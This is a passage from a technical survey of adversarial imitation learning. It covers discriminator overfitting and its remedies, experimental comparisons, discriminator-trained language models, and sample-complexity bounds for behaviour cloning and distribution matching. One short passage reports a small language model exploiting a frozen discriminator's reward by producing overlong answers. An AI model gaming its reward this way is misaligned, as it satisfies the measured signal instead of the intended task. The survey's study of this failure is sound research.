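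More demonstrations should fix this failure, even though the extra blocks are irrelevant to the task. If the expert's and the learner's layouts come from the same distribution, no reward based on layout has a true gap, and the measured gap shrinks as recordings accumulate. In a separate experiment, Żołna and colleagues changed the gripper's colour in the demonstrations. The standard discriminator's learner got worse at lifting, and more recordings of the same gripper would not have helped. *SeMAIL* (2023) covers a similar case, in which the expert and the learner had different video backgrounds. An earlier method's discriminator gave the learner's behaviour a probability near zero, but once the new method filtered out the background, the probability was close to 0.5.

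The remedy of Żołna and colleagues uses the first ten frames of each episode, which show the scene but almost none of the task. Training reverses the discriminator's objective on these frames whenever it classifies at least half of them correctly. On the task with extra blocks, this raised the score from about 30 to about 180. The remedy also removes any reward that depends on what the opening frames show, such as one for starting with the arm in a safe position.

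In another experiment, they isolated the effect of an uninformative reward by replacing the discriminator with a rule that gave every expert frame a reward of 1 and every learner frame a reward of 0. The learner learned nothing on the task with the extra blocks, but on the simple lifting task it still reached about half the score of their method, probably because it also trained on the expert frames and their reward of 1.

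### Limiting the information in the discriminator

In *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018) tried to keep the discriminator from separating expert states from learner states too sharply. Their discriminator encodes each state as 128 numbers with random noise, and a single logistic unit classifies the noisy code. Training limits the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each code's distribution from a standard normal, keeping the average over an equal mix of expert and learner states at about 0.5 or below.

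For example, suppose the code is a single number, 1 for expert states and −1 for learner states, with noise of variance 1. The divergence is then 0.5 for every state, the maximum allowed. The noise moves 16% of the codes to the wrong side of zero, so the best classifier outputs only 0.88 at 1 and 0.12 at −1. The policy's reward uses the code without noise, so it ranges from 0.13 to 2.1, with intermediate values for states encoded between −1 and 1.

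Because the limit applies to an average, it restricts common differences more than rare ones. A code of 6 for an event that occurs in 1% of states, and 0 for all other states, uses only 0.18 of the budget, so the discriminator can still detect a rare crash. The bottleneck is more likely to make the discriminator miss one common difference because of another. If speed uses the whole budget, the encoder cannot encode comfort until the learner's speed is close to the expert's.

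Peng and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on five skills, each from one motion-capture recording of about 100 samples. The table gives the average joint-rotation error, in radians, over three runs.

| Training signal | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard discriminator | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| With gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
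| With bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| With both | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Reward written by hand | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The error measures how far the humanoid's motion is from the same recording it was trained on, so a perfect replay would score zero. These results support using the bottleneck to keep the reward informative, but they do not show whether it reduces memorising.

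For each of two mazes, Peng and colleagues learned a reward function in the maze and used it to train a new policy in its mirror image. In the larger maze, where the expert's return was 153, the standard method reached about 0, the information bottleneck 74, and the bottleneck with a gradient penalty 157. An encoder with noise but no limit on information reached 62, but results varied too much over five runs to distinguish this from 74. The limit made a clearer difference in the smaller maze, where the return was −10 with the limit, −26 without it, and −5 for the expert.

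### Which tests the other remedies remove

Each common remedy makes some test rewards harder or impossible for the discriminator to represent. The learner may then do badly on those rewards without affecting the training signal.

A gradient penalty usually acts only at or near the training data. Suppose it keeps the discriminator's slope below 1, with position scaled from 0 to 1. A car that stops 0.01 short of a wall and one that touches it can then differ in reward by at most 0.01, even if the user cares only about contact. The penalty makes a flat reward less likely, but the discriminator can still memorise the recordings, because the distance to the nearest recording is also a smooth function.

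Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, so no layer can stretch distances. With common activation functions, the whole network has a slope of at most 1. This hides the same sharp differences from the discriminator as the gradient penalty does. Spectral normalisation also excludes networks with one steep layer and one flat layer, even when their overall slope is modest. In the bound that Xu and colleagues use, the factor that grows with depth becomes 1. In Żołna and colleagues' experiments, spectral normalisation did slightly better than the standard discriminator but still failed with the extra blocks, because a discriminator that can locate the red block can usually locate the others.

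Data augmentation distorts the images at random before the discriminator receives them. Żołna and colleagues changed brightness, contrast and saturation, cropped and rotated the images, and added noise. The discriminator can then no longer rely on exact pixel values or other details the distortions change, such as a slight tilt of the block. Augmentation raised the standard objective's score from about 115 to 165 on simple lifting, but only from 5 to 30 with the extra blocks. Cropping and rotation move all the blocks together, so the discriminator can still memorise their relative positions. The method with the early-frame constraint also needed augmentation on the task with extra blocks, scoring about 10 without it and 180 with it.

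Early stopping can refer to two remedies. One stops updating the discriminator while its accuracy is high, which limits the discriminator to functions that training can reach in a few steps. Differences that take longer to learn, such as rare or subtle ones, may never enter the reward. The other, which Żołna and colleagues call actor early stopping, ends the learner's episodes early. The discriminator is then trained on few successful states from the learner and keeps associating success with the expert. This remedy leaves the class of functions unchanged but removes the end of the episode from the comparison. If the learner often drops the block after lifting it, the discriminator may have no examples of that.

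### A comparison of 500,000 agents

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) ran the largest comparison of these remedies in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, training more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks. Each task had 11 demonstrations, from which they kept only every twentieth state-action pair. They randomly varied more than 50 design choices, including seven ways to regularise the discriminator. They compared options by the 95th percentile of the resulting scores, roughly the best result from 13 random configurations.

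Spectral normalisation performed best overall in Orsini and colleagues' comparison of regularisers. The gradient penalty did slightly worse, level with dropout and weight decay, two standard methods from supervised learning. On the four easiest locomotion tasks, the best configurations did very well with no explicit regulariser, so those tasks alone are a poor test of a new one. Without regularisation, the best learning rate for the discriminator was 10⁻⁶, less than a hundredth of the policy's best rate. Orsini and colleagues suspect that such slow learning acts as a regulariser, as stopping the updates would.

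Discriminators with a single hidden layer gave the best results on every task. The width of that layer generally mattered little unless it was very small, but narrower layers worked significantly better with human demonstrations. Regularisation also helped more with human demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues infer that a discriminator overfits more easily to the quirks of human behaviour than to those of a trained policy.

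The human recordings covered only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail. People ended a recording when they considered the task complete, while the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so the learner may be unable to match the recorded speed. On these tasks, hiding the actions from the discriminator improved performance. This is consistent with a real difference between the human and learner data that the learner could not remove. A smaller discriminator helps in such cases only if it happens to ignore that difference.

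The study also shows why a high score is weak evidence of a good discriminator. In several tasks the episode ends when the robot falls. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, so it favours long episodes whatever the discriminator has learned. It did much better than the alternatives on these tasks, but the advantage disappeared when Orsini and colleagues used a standard correction for episode length.

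### A fixed kernel against trained discriminators

A designer can use a discriminator that needs no training instead of restraining a trained one. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2021) gave each method the same tuning budget and five runs on four locomotion tasks. The best new method used a kernel instead of a trained discriminator. Its reward for a state-action pair is the pair's average similarity to the expert's pairs minus its average similarity to the learner's. Up to scale, this is the explicit formula for the worst reward in a kernel family.

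| Task | Recordings | Behaviour cloning | Best of three adversarial methods | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 571 | 629 | 499 | 591 |
| HalfCheetah | 787 | 509 | 24 | 226 |
| Hopper | 1,078 | 1,006 | 497 | 1,193 |
| Walker2d | 1,107 | 220 | 519 | 645 |

The kernel method beat all three adversarial methods on every task, even though the adversarial methods all used a gradient penalty. Each dataset kept one in twenty of its original million steps, or about 50,000 pairs, so a shortage of demonstrations is unlikely to explain the adversarial methods' poor scores. Unstable training is a more likely explanation.

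However, the comparison does not confirm the theory of kernel families. On half the tasks, tuning switched off the term for similarity to the learner's own behaviour, so the remaining reward favours the most typical expert behaviour and no longer measures a gap between two distributions. The reinforcement learning algorithm was also weak. Given the true reward on Walker2d, it reached only 536, less than half the score of the recordings. The kernel also used more than 10 gigabytes of memory, and because it cannot learn which features matter, an irrelevant variable affects the similarity as much as a relevant one.

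### Language models and robots, 2025 and 2026

Developers now use discriminators to train language models on written answers, where each question is a one-step problem. The same failures occur, but discriminators can also separate too little. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains a language model both to answer questions and to act as a critic that identifies the expert's answers. When the critic saw one answer at a time, its task became harder as the policy improved. With a policy as good as the expert, the critic could do no better than chance, and the reward became noise. Cai and colleagues instead show the critic an expert answer and a policy answer together and allow ties, which they found crucial for performance. They also keep old answers in the critic's training data so that it can still detect earlier differences.

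A discriminator that stops learning fails differently, because the model it trains can learn to exploit it. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), a small model learned from a larger model's answers. With a frozen discriminator, the small model began to exploit the reward after about 300 steps, producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the larger model's. When the discriminator kept training, the small model remained stable for thousands of steps. Adding more of the larger model's answers would not reliably fix the frozen discriminator on its own, because the discriminator also needs examples of the small model's new mistakes. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) analyses this dependence explicitly and stabilises the reward by reusing some comparisons.

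Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) warn in *Right in the Right Way* that a discriminator given raw text can also rely on irrelevant differences, such as verbosity, word choice or formatting. They therefore give it only selected features, such as a short description of a story or the corrected program without the model's reasoning. This excludes every reward function that depends on the omitted text, so a learner could reason badly without the discriminator penalizing it.

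The experiment on 22,000 human bug fixes shows that a discriminator may miss differences that matter. The discriminator received the problem, the faulty program and the proposed fix, so in principle it could have rewarded correct fixes. Training on its output alone produced small, human-like edits but did not improve correctness. Adding a reward for passing the tests raised accuracy from 50% to 65%. The theory considers the worst reward in the class, but a trained discriminator finds only the differences that are easy to learn, so the worst gap it measures can be too small.

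In *GLARE*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) paired a 7-billion-parameter model with a 3-billion-parameter discriminator to predict how meetings continue. The smaller discriminator takes less compute, and they also intended it to limit the risk of the discriminator dominating the learner too early.

Two robotics experiments show that lowering the discriminator's accuracy is not enough to make the learner perform well. In *TAD* (2026), a combination of changes brought accuracy down to about 0.78, but task success stayed near the baseline at 26.2%. A reward of pure random noise produced a temporary peak of 42% during training, so a single good checkpoint is weak evidence that a reward is useful. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a study of a table game, the discriminator's accuracy was only 55–60%, yet the learner played poorly. Training froze the discriminator according to its accuracy, so the near-chance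 figure may result from the freezing rather than from the learner resembling the expert. The expert's actions stayed within 0.2 metres per second while the learner's reached 1.0, so the discriminator could have told them apart by speed alone.

### The missing joint experiment

The theory predicts that a larger discriminator class needs more demonstrations. In *On Generalization and Distributional Update for Mimicking Observations with Adequate Exploration*, for example, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) conclude from such a bound that a well-controlled reward class ensures generalisation. None of these experiments tests the prediction directly by varying both the number of demonstrations and the discriminator's capacity. Orsini and colleagues varied the discriminator's size but always used 11 demonstrations. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) varied only the number of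 demonstrations, and its average scores with one, five, ten and all available trajectories were 99.1, 98.7, 99.1 and 99.7.

Those nearly equal scores also show that the return under one true reward is a poor measure for such a test, because a learner can reach expert level on that reward while the discriminator memorises the demonstrations. The difference between the discriminator's average outputs on training and held-out demonstrations would measure memorisation directly. If the bounds based on weight norms correctly describe how this difference grows, doubling the norm limit should require four times as many demonstrations to keep it constant. Under the bounds based on parameter counts, doubling the number of parameters should require about twice as many. Training each network size with several different numbers of demonstrations would show which type of bound, if either, predicts how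 many are needed.

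## Guarantees against every bounded reward, 2020 to 2024

Every remedy for an overly powerful discriminator removes some rewards from the family. A designer who cannot say which rewards matter may want a guarantee under every reward between 0 and 1. When states vary continuously, the two-term inequality gives no useful bound for this family, because the estimation error stays at 1. It does give a useful bound when there are finitely many states. Several papers from 2020 onwards improved on that bound, mainly with algorithms that copy the expert's actions instead of matching its averages.

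In most of these papers, the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and the return is the sum over H steps, so returns can reach H. This section divides every gap by H, which puts all returns between 0 and 1. A published bound of |S|H²/m, for |S| states and m demonstrations, therefore appears below as |S|H/m.

### Counting events

Suppose the reward depends only on the state. The difference between the expert's true return and its recorded average is then the sum, over all states, of each state's reward times the error in its recorded visit frequency. This sum is largest when the reward is 1 wherever the error is positive and 0 elsewhere. It is therefore enough to consider rewards with values 0 and 1, and there are 2^|S| of these, one for each set of states.

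Each demonstration supplies one number per set, the share of its time that it spends there. By Hoeffding's inequality, the demonstrations understate a given share by more than t with probability at most exp(−2mt²). If they overstate one set, they understate its complement by the same amount, so this one-sided limit is enough. A union bound over all sets keeps the estimation error below t with probability at least 1 − δ when

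m ≥ (|S| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2t²).

The log-cardinality of the family is |S| ln 2, so the error is roughly √(|S|/m).

On the grid of 128 by 128 cells, |S| is 16,384. The estimation error counts twice, so a gap of at most 0.1 requires t = 0.05, and at 95% confidence the formula gives 2.3 million demonstrations. The 2007 formula gave about 24,000 for the same cells, but its guarantee was vacuous for a reward of 1 throughout a block of 256 cells. With 2.3 million demonstrations, the gap is guaranteed to be at most 0.1 for that block and for every other set of cells.

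The growth with |S| does not come merely from using the union bound. If each demonstration were a single cell drawn uniformly, the expected error would be about 0.4√(|S|/m), and reducing it to 0.05 would take about a million demonstrations.

Rewards that also depend on the action do not increase the number of demonstrations needed if the expert is deterministic, because it takes only one action in each state. For a stochastic expert, the number of state-action pairs replaces |S|.

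### Copying actions instead of matching frequencies

A learner that takes the expert's actions visits every state as often as the expert does, even if it does not know how often that is. If the expert is deterministic, a single recorded visit to a state reveals its action there. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) worked out how many demonstrations this saves. Their policies may use a different rule at each time step, so behaviour cloning copies the recorded action in every state that appears in the demonstrations at that step and acts arbitrarily elsewhere.

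Suppose the expert is in a given state at a given step with probability p. All m demonstrations miss that state at that step with probability (1 − p)^m, so a new expert trajectory visits it there when no demonstration has with probability p(1 − p)^m. This is at most about 0.37/m for any p. Adding this up over states and steps shows that a new expert trajectory meets an unrecorded state with expected probability at most 0.37|S|H/m. The learner and the expert act alike until that happens, so the value gap is no larger than this probability.

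The argument does not depend on the reward, so the guarantee holds uniformly over all bounded rewards. Rajaraman and colleagues prove a rate of |S|H/m for the expected gap. Their bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ adds a term of order √|S|·H·log(H/δ)/m.

With 100 states and 100 steps, an expected gap ε of 0.1 takes about 37,000 demonstrations by copying. Matching frequencies takes about 10,000 if the dynamics are known. For a gap of 0.01, copying takes fewer demonstrations, 370,000 compared with a million for matching, because the number grows as 1/ε for copying and as 1/ε² for matching.

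No other method can beat |S|H/m by more than a constant factor without knowing the dynamics. The proof uses an environment where the expert's action in any ordinary state leads to a fresh draw from the starting distribution, and every other action leads to a dead end with no further reward. Nearly all the states are rare, each with a probability of about 1/m, so the demonstrations miss a constant fraction of them. The learner has to guess in the missed states, and one wrong guess loses the reward for the rest of the episode.

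Letting the learner question the expert during training does not help in this environment. The learner can avoid the dead end and see more states only by following the expert, which gives it the same information as recorded demonstrations.

For an expert that acts at random, the learner in the same paper copies the recorded frequency of each action. Its expected gap is at most of order |S|H·log(m)/m, which is close to the deterministic rate, but this is an average over data sets for one fixed reward, and positive and negative gaps cancel in it.

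In a simple one-step problem, the expert turns left or right with equal probability. If 53% of the demonstrations show left turns, the learner earns 0.03 more than the expert under a reward for left turns and 0.03 less under a reward for right turns. Averaged over many data sets, the gap between expert and learner is zero under either reward, but on almost every data set the learner does worse than the expert under one of the two rewards, by about 0.4/√m on average. A uniform guarantee for this expert therefore needs on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations, even with a single state and two rewards.

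### What known dynamics save

When the dynamics are known, copying wastes some of the data because it does nothing sensible in unrecorded states. Matching can depart from the expert's recorded actions. This happens in a two-state environment described by Swamy and colleagues, where the state the expert reaches is random. They prove that matching's gap there is of order 1/√m with constant probability. Training both learners and keeping the better one is not enough, because a single environment can combine the difficulties of both.

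In 2020, Rajaraman and colleagues proposed MIMIC-MD, a hybrid method for deterministic experts. It splits the demonstrations into two halves and copies every action recorded in the first. In states missing from the first half, it chooses actions by matching, but only over trajectories that have already visited such a state. It takes the frequencies of those trajectories from the second half.

Such trajectories are rare, so their frequencies have small sampling errors. If their total probability is q, the expected error is about ½√(|S|q/m) instead of ½√(|S|/m). Since q is of order |S|H/m, the error is of order |S|√H/m. With 100 states, 100 steps and 50,000 demonstrations in each half, q is at most about 0.07, and the expected error at a given step falls from about 0.022 to 0.006.

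MIMIC-MD reduces the rate from |S|H/m to |S|√H/m. The 2020 lower bound for known dynamics was only |S|/m, which left open whether the factor √H was necessary. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) showed that it is in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, by proving a lower bound of order √H/m that holds with as few as three states.

The 2021 paper also shows that the factor can disappear if the expert is optimal for the true reward. With such an expert, a different algorithm achieves 1/m in problems with three states and a reward only at the last step. This result cannot support a uniform guarantee over all bounded rewards, because an expert that is optimal under one reward is usually far from optimal under the opposite one.

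### Replay estimation

MIMIC-MD depends on whether the recordings contain exactly the same state, which almost never happens when states vary continuously. Swamy and colleagues extend the idea with replay estimation, which needs a simulator of the environment but no further demonstrations.

The method trains a behaviour-cloning policy on half the demonstrations and runs it many times in the simulator. In the two-state environment, ten demonstrations might show one state seven times. The cloned policy has learned the expert's only action, so 10,000 simulated runs reach each state about half the time, and the standard error of the estimated frequency falls from 0.16 to 0.005. The replays remove the part of the estimation error that comes from chance in the environment, but they add no information about the expert's choices.

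Replays are misleading wherever the cloned policy is wrong. A function M therefore assigns each state and step a number between 0 and 1, which is high where the clone probably agrees with the expert. The weight P of a state in a trajectory is the product of M over all the states up to that point. For any test reward f, the estimate of the expert's average is

(average of f·P over the replays) + (average of f·(1 − P) over the other half of the demonstrations).

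If M is 0.9 at each of the first three states, the third state has weight 0.73 in the replays and 0.27 in the recordings. The product is needed because an early mistake distorts the frequencies of all later states, including those where the clone's action is correct. The learner then matches these improved estimates instead of the raw averages.

For finitely many states, replay estimation reaches the same rate as MIMIC-MD. When the expert's policy is a linear classifier on d features, the gap is of order d^(5/4)·√H/m, up to logarithmic factors. On several continuous control tasks, replay estimation improved the learner's return across a range of data set sizes. The method's weakness is the choice of M, because if M is high where the clone is wrong, the replays repeat the error, and more replays do not reduce it.

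### When later steps reveal the right action

None of these rates explains why adversarial imitation succeeds with a handful of demonstrations in tasks of 1,000 steps, because √(|S|/m) is above 1 with so few. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for a special class of problems. Its learner chooses the policy whose state-action distributions are closest to the recorded ones in total variation distance, summed over the steps.

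The problems in the class resemble robot walking tasks. A wrong action leads to a bad state, such as lying on the ground, where the agent stays forever and earns no reward. The expert's action keeps the agent among the good states.

Suppose the learner reaches a good state at step 3 that no demonstration contains at that step. A wrong action would put it in a bad state from step 4 onwards, and the demonstrations never contain bad states. The expert's action leads back to states that the demonstrations contain at later steps. Minimising the distance at those steps therefore selects the right action, even though no demonstration shows it. The last step is the only one with no later steps to guide the choice.

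Xu and colleagues prove that the gap is at most of order 1/H and at most of order √(|S|/m)/H. At 1,000 steps, the first bound is about 0.001, regardless of the number of demonstrations. A learner that follows the expert at every step but the last has a gap of at most 1/H under any reward between 0 and 1, so the uniform guarantee holds even when the estimation error is large. In experiments, they also found small gaps alongside large estimation errors.

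The benefit comes from the dynamics and disappears if every state is absorbing, meaning that the agent stays where it started for the whole episode. Later steps then contain no information about the right action, and the same paper shows that the worst-case rate √(|S|/m) is tight for this learner. The favourable result covers finite state spaces and deterministic experts, and its definition of a wrong action does not fit tasks in which most mistakes are easy to correct.

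### Log loss and the demonstrator class

In problems with finitely many states, the rates for matching, copying and MIMIC-MD all grow with the number of states. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) replaces that number with the size of a demonstrator class Π, a set of policies that contains the expert. The learner knows Π but not which member is the expert. The reward can be any function whose return lies between 0 and 1.

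The argument is simplest when every policy in Π is deterministic. For a candidate policy, let ρ be the probability that an expert trajectory contains at least one step where the candidate would act differently. The candidate agrees with all m demonstrations with probability (1 − ρ)^m, which is at most exp(−ρm). With probability at least 1 − δ, by a union bound over the candidates, every candidate that agrees with all the demonstrations has ρ ≤ ln(|Π|/δ)/m. The value gap is at most ρ under every reward, because the candidate and the expert produce the same trajectory unless they disagree at some step.

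For a class of e¹⁰⁰ policies and 95% confidence, this gives 1,030 demonstrations for a gap of 0.1 and 10,300 for a gap of 0.01. The formula includes neither the number of rewards nor the length of the task, H. Earlier analyses of behaviour cloning bounded the average error per step and then multiplied it by H. This analysis avoids the multiplication by counting faulty trajectories instead of faulty steps.

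Almost any stochastic policy could have produced the recordings, so the learner needs to measure how well each candidate fits them. Foster and colleagues use the log loss, the sum of log(1/π(a|s)) over all recorded steps, where π(a|s) is the probability that the candidate takes the recorded action. A trajectory's probability is the product of these probabilities and the transition probabilities, which are the same for every candidate. Minimising the log loss therefore selects the policy that makes the recordings most probable, and the learner does not need to know the dynamics.

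The result is a bound on the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions p and q over whole trajectories,

D² = Σ (√p − √q)²,

where the sum runs over all possible trajectories. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that never overlap. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's D² from the expert is at most 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/m. The proof is standard:

1. Take a candidate at distance D and divide its probability of a demonstration by the expert's. The expected square root of this ratio is 1 − D²/2.
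2. Over m independent demonstrations, the expected square root of the product of the ratios is (1 − D²/2)^m, which is at most exp(−mD²/2). By Markov's inequality, the candidate fits the recordings at least as well as the expert with at most this probability.
3. If D² exceeds 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/m, the probability is below δ/|Π|. A union bound rules out all such candidates together. The selected policy fits at least as well as the expert, because the expert is in Π, so it is not one of them.

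The union bound here is over policies, whereas the guarantees for linear rewards and neural networks took it over rewards, so when D² is small, the guarantee holds for every bounded reward at once.

### From the distance to the value gap

If the expert is deterministic, any trajectory in which the learner departs from it has probability zero under the expert. Each such trajectory adds its full probability under the learner to D², so the learner departs from the expert with probability at most D², and the gap is also at most D². The published theorem has a constant of 4 and gives a gap of at most 8 ln(2|Π|/δ)/m. With either constant, the number of demonstrations needed for a gap of at most ε grows as log|Π|/ε.

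An expert that acts randomly requires more demonstrations. In the example of left and right turns, frequencies of 50% and 53% give D² = 0.0009, while the gap under the worse reward is 0.03, the square root of D². Limiting the gap to ε therefore requires D² to be about ε², so the number of demonstrations grows as log|Π|/ε².

Foster and colleagues connect the two cases through a variance σ², which measures how much the expert's own random choices affect its expected return. At each step, take the difference between the expected return after the chosen action and the average over the expert's possible actions, square it, and average over the expert's behaviour. The variance σ² is the sum of these averages over the steps. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of demonstrations that suffices is

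σ² log(|Π|/δ)/ε² + log(|Π|/δ)/ε.

The value gap is minus the expected sum of these differences along the learner's trajectories. The sum has mean 0 and variance σ² along the expert's trajectories. Switching from the expert's distribution to the learner's changes the expected sum by at most about D times its typical size, σ, so the gap is at most about σD plus a smaller term. If the expert is deterministic, σ is 0 and only the smaller term, which shrinks faster, remains.

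Since σ² depends on the reward, a uniform guarantee has to use the largest σ² over the family. If the expert picks one of two routes at random and stays on it, a reward for being on the left route gives σ² = 1/4, the maximum on this scale. The variance is much smaller when no action can change the later rewards by more than a few steps' worth. If the limit is C steps' worth, σ² is at most C²/H, which is 0.001 for C = 1 and H = 1,000.

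Matching lower bounds show that both powers of ε are necessary, even with only two policies and two rewards. For deterministic experts, the two policies differ only in one starting state, which occurs with probability about 1/m. With constant probability, none of the m demonstrations starts there, so the learner has to guess. A wrong guess loses the whole return from that state, which gives a gap of order 1/m.

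For random experts, one policy slightly prefers action a and the other slightly prefers action b, while the reward function rewards only a or only b. Since the learner knows neither the expert nor the reward, it has to match how often the expert takes each action, and its gap is of order σ/√m with probability at least 1/8. Both bounds also hold for learners that can query the expert during training.

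### Where the horizon went

The absence of H is consistent with the lower bound of |S|H/m because log|Π| itself grows with H when a policy can use a separate rule for each step. With |A| actions, there are then |A|^(H|S|) deterministic policies, so log|Π| is H|S| ln|A|. If one rule applies at every step, log|Π| is only |S| ln|A|. For 100 states, four actions and 100 steps, the two values are about 13,900 and 139.

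Foster and colleagues tested this by varying the length of the task while keeping the expert's return on a fixed scale. The gap did not increase noticeably with length on Walker2d, a simulated walker, or on the Atari game BeamRider. It did increase in a task of closing brackets in the correct order. The product of the weight norms in the expert's network also grew with length in that task, which suggests that longer sequences required a more complex policy. Each experiment used one true reward, so none of them tests the uniform guarantee.

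Every gap is on the 0-to-1 scale, so the rates can be compared directly. The last two columns are for 100 states, four actions and 100 steps, and leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Learner | Requires | Demonstrations | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching frequencies | Known dynamics | \|S\|/ε² | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Copying, separate rule per step | Deterministic expert | \|S\|H/ε | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
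| MIMIC-MD or replay estimation | Deterministic expert, known dynamics | \|S\|√H/ε | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Log loss, one rule for all steps | Deterministic expert in Π | log\|Π\|/ε | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| Log loss, class of the same size, σ² = 1/4 | Random expert in Π | σ² log\|Π\|/ε² | 3,500 | 350,000 |

The numbers in the log-loss rows are smaller partly because those results assume that the expert uses the same rule at every step, which the tabular methods do not require.

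*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) gives a longer comparison on the same scale, replacing ε with Hε in bounds for returns up to H. For total variation matching on problems with inescapable bad states, it lists |S|/ε², which is the converted worst-case rate. Converting the favourable rate the same way gives |S|/(H²ε²).

Their comparison also indicates how many episodes a method must run to learn the dynamics when it doesn't already know them. One method still needs |S|√H/ε demonstrations, but it also runs on the order of H|S|²|A|/ε² episodes of its own, or 400 million in the example above at ε = 0.1.

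### The assumption that the expert is in the class

The guarantee for log loss depends on the assumption that Π contains the expert. Suppose the best policy in Π disagrees with a deterministic expert on an average fraction e of steps. For behaviour cloning that minimises the number of wrong actions, Foster and colleagues give a bound with an extra term of order eH, which they state is tight in general. If e is 0.001 and the task has 1,000 steps, the bound is vacuous for any number of demonstrations.

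The factor H disappears if some policy in Π is close to the expert in chi-squared divergence over whole trajectories. This is a much stricter condition, because the divergence is infinite if the policy gives probability zero to anything the expert might do.

A larger class makes the assumption more likely to hold but increases log|Π|, and an expert with many equally good options can require a very large class. In one of Foster and colleagues' examples, the expert chooses at random from a hidden half of N actions, all of which lead to the full return. Here log|Π| is of order N, and any learner that must output a policy from the class needs on the order of N demonstrations.

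A learner free to choose any policy could repeat the first recorded action forever and earn the full return after one demonstration. It would fail under a reward that credits every action in the hidden half except that one, and a guarantee for all bounded rewards has to cover that case. Someone who cares about only a few rewards could need fewer demonstrations, but not necessarily with log loss. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that likelihood training can fail when only the reward class is small.

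## Bounding the reward class or the demonstrator class, 2024 to 2026

Joshi and colleagues distinguish two assumptions. Under the demonstrator class assumption, the learner knows a class Π that contains the expert, and the reward can be any bounded function. Under the reward class assumption, the learner knows a class R that contains the true reward, and the expert can be any policy.

The argument for a small reward class is that good work is often easier to describe than the person who produced it. A mathematics problem can have millions of valid written solutions. A model of the demonstrators would have to capture how particular students choose among them, down to wording and punctuation, while a reward class only has to capture correctness. The guarantee therefore still holds if the expert changes style or several experts take turns.

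An advantage of assuming a small demonstrator class is that the guarantee covers rewards nobody listed. For example, if the expert's answers are polite and cautious, a learner that matches the expert's whole distribution is polite and cautious too. Minimizing log loss also requires no knowledge of the dynamics and no search for the worst reward, and developers already use it to fine-tune language models on written answers.

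All returns below are again between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise.

### Small reward classes with unknown dynamics

When the dynamics are known, the two-term inequality already gives a bound that depends on the reward class alone. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation*, proved a similar bound for a learner that has to explore the environment itself. Their algorithm, OPT-AIL, repeats four steps:

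1. Run the current policy for one episode.
2. Choose a reward from R with a no-regret algorithm, one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. A reward's loss is the learner's return under it minus the average over the demonstrations, so the algorithm favours rewards under which the learner falls short.
3. Fit Q-values for that reward to all the episodes so far. The objective includes a bonus for a high predicted return from the starting state, which makes the learner try actions whose consequences are still uncertain.
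4. Switch to the policy that takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

The output is a policy chosen at random from those of all the rounds. Its value gap under the true reward is the average of the rounds' gaps. The proof splits each round's gap into two parts. The first is the gap under the reward chosen in that round, which exploration keeps small on average. The second is the gap under the true reward minus the gap under the chosen one, which the no-regret algorithm keeps small on average. The demonstrations are used only to choose the rewards.

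For returns up to H, the theorem requires on the order of H² log N(R)/ε² demonstrations, or log N(R)/ε² if returns are scaled to between 0 and 1. Here N(R) is the largest covering number of the reward class at any single step, which can be far smaller than that of the whole class. Suppose a task has 100 steps and 1,000 candidate reward functions at each. If the estimated average for every function at every step is accurate to within 0.05, so is the average over the steps for every combination of functions. Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound over the 100,000 pairs of step and function therefore requires about 3,000 demonstrations for an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence. A union bound over all 1,000¹⁰⁰ combinations would require 139,000.

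Xu and colleagues conclude that OPT-AIL improves on behaviour cloning by a factor of H. The factor comes from allowing a separate policy at each step, and it disappears if the expert uses the same policy at every step. Their comparison also compares a reward class with a policy class, and which is smaller depends on the task.

On the 0-to-1 scale, the learner also needs on the order of H²d·log(N(Q)N(R))/ε² episodes, where N(Q) is the covering number of the Q-value class and d, the generalised eluder coefficient, measures how hard the environment is to explore. With 100 steps and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the learner needs 100·log N(R) demonstrations and 1,000,000·d·log(N(Q)N(R)) episodes.

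The theorem also requires the Q-value class to contain the optimal Q-values for every reward in R. If the learner takes any Q-function in the class and computes the Q-values one step earlier under any reward in R, the result must also be in the class. Both conditions become harder to meet as R grows, and more demonstrations do not help if the class fails to meet them.

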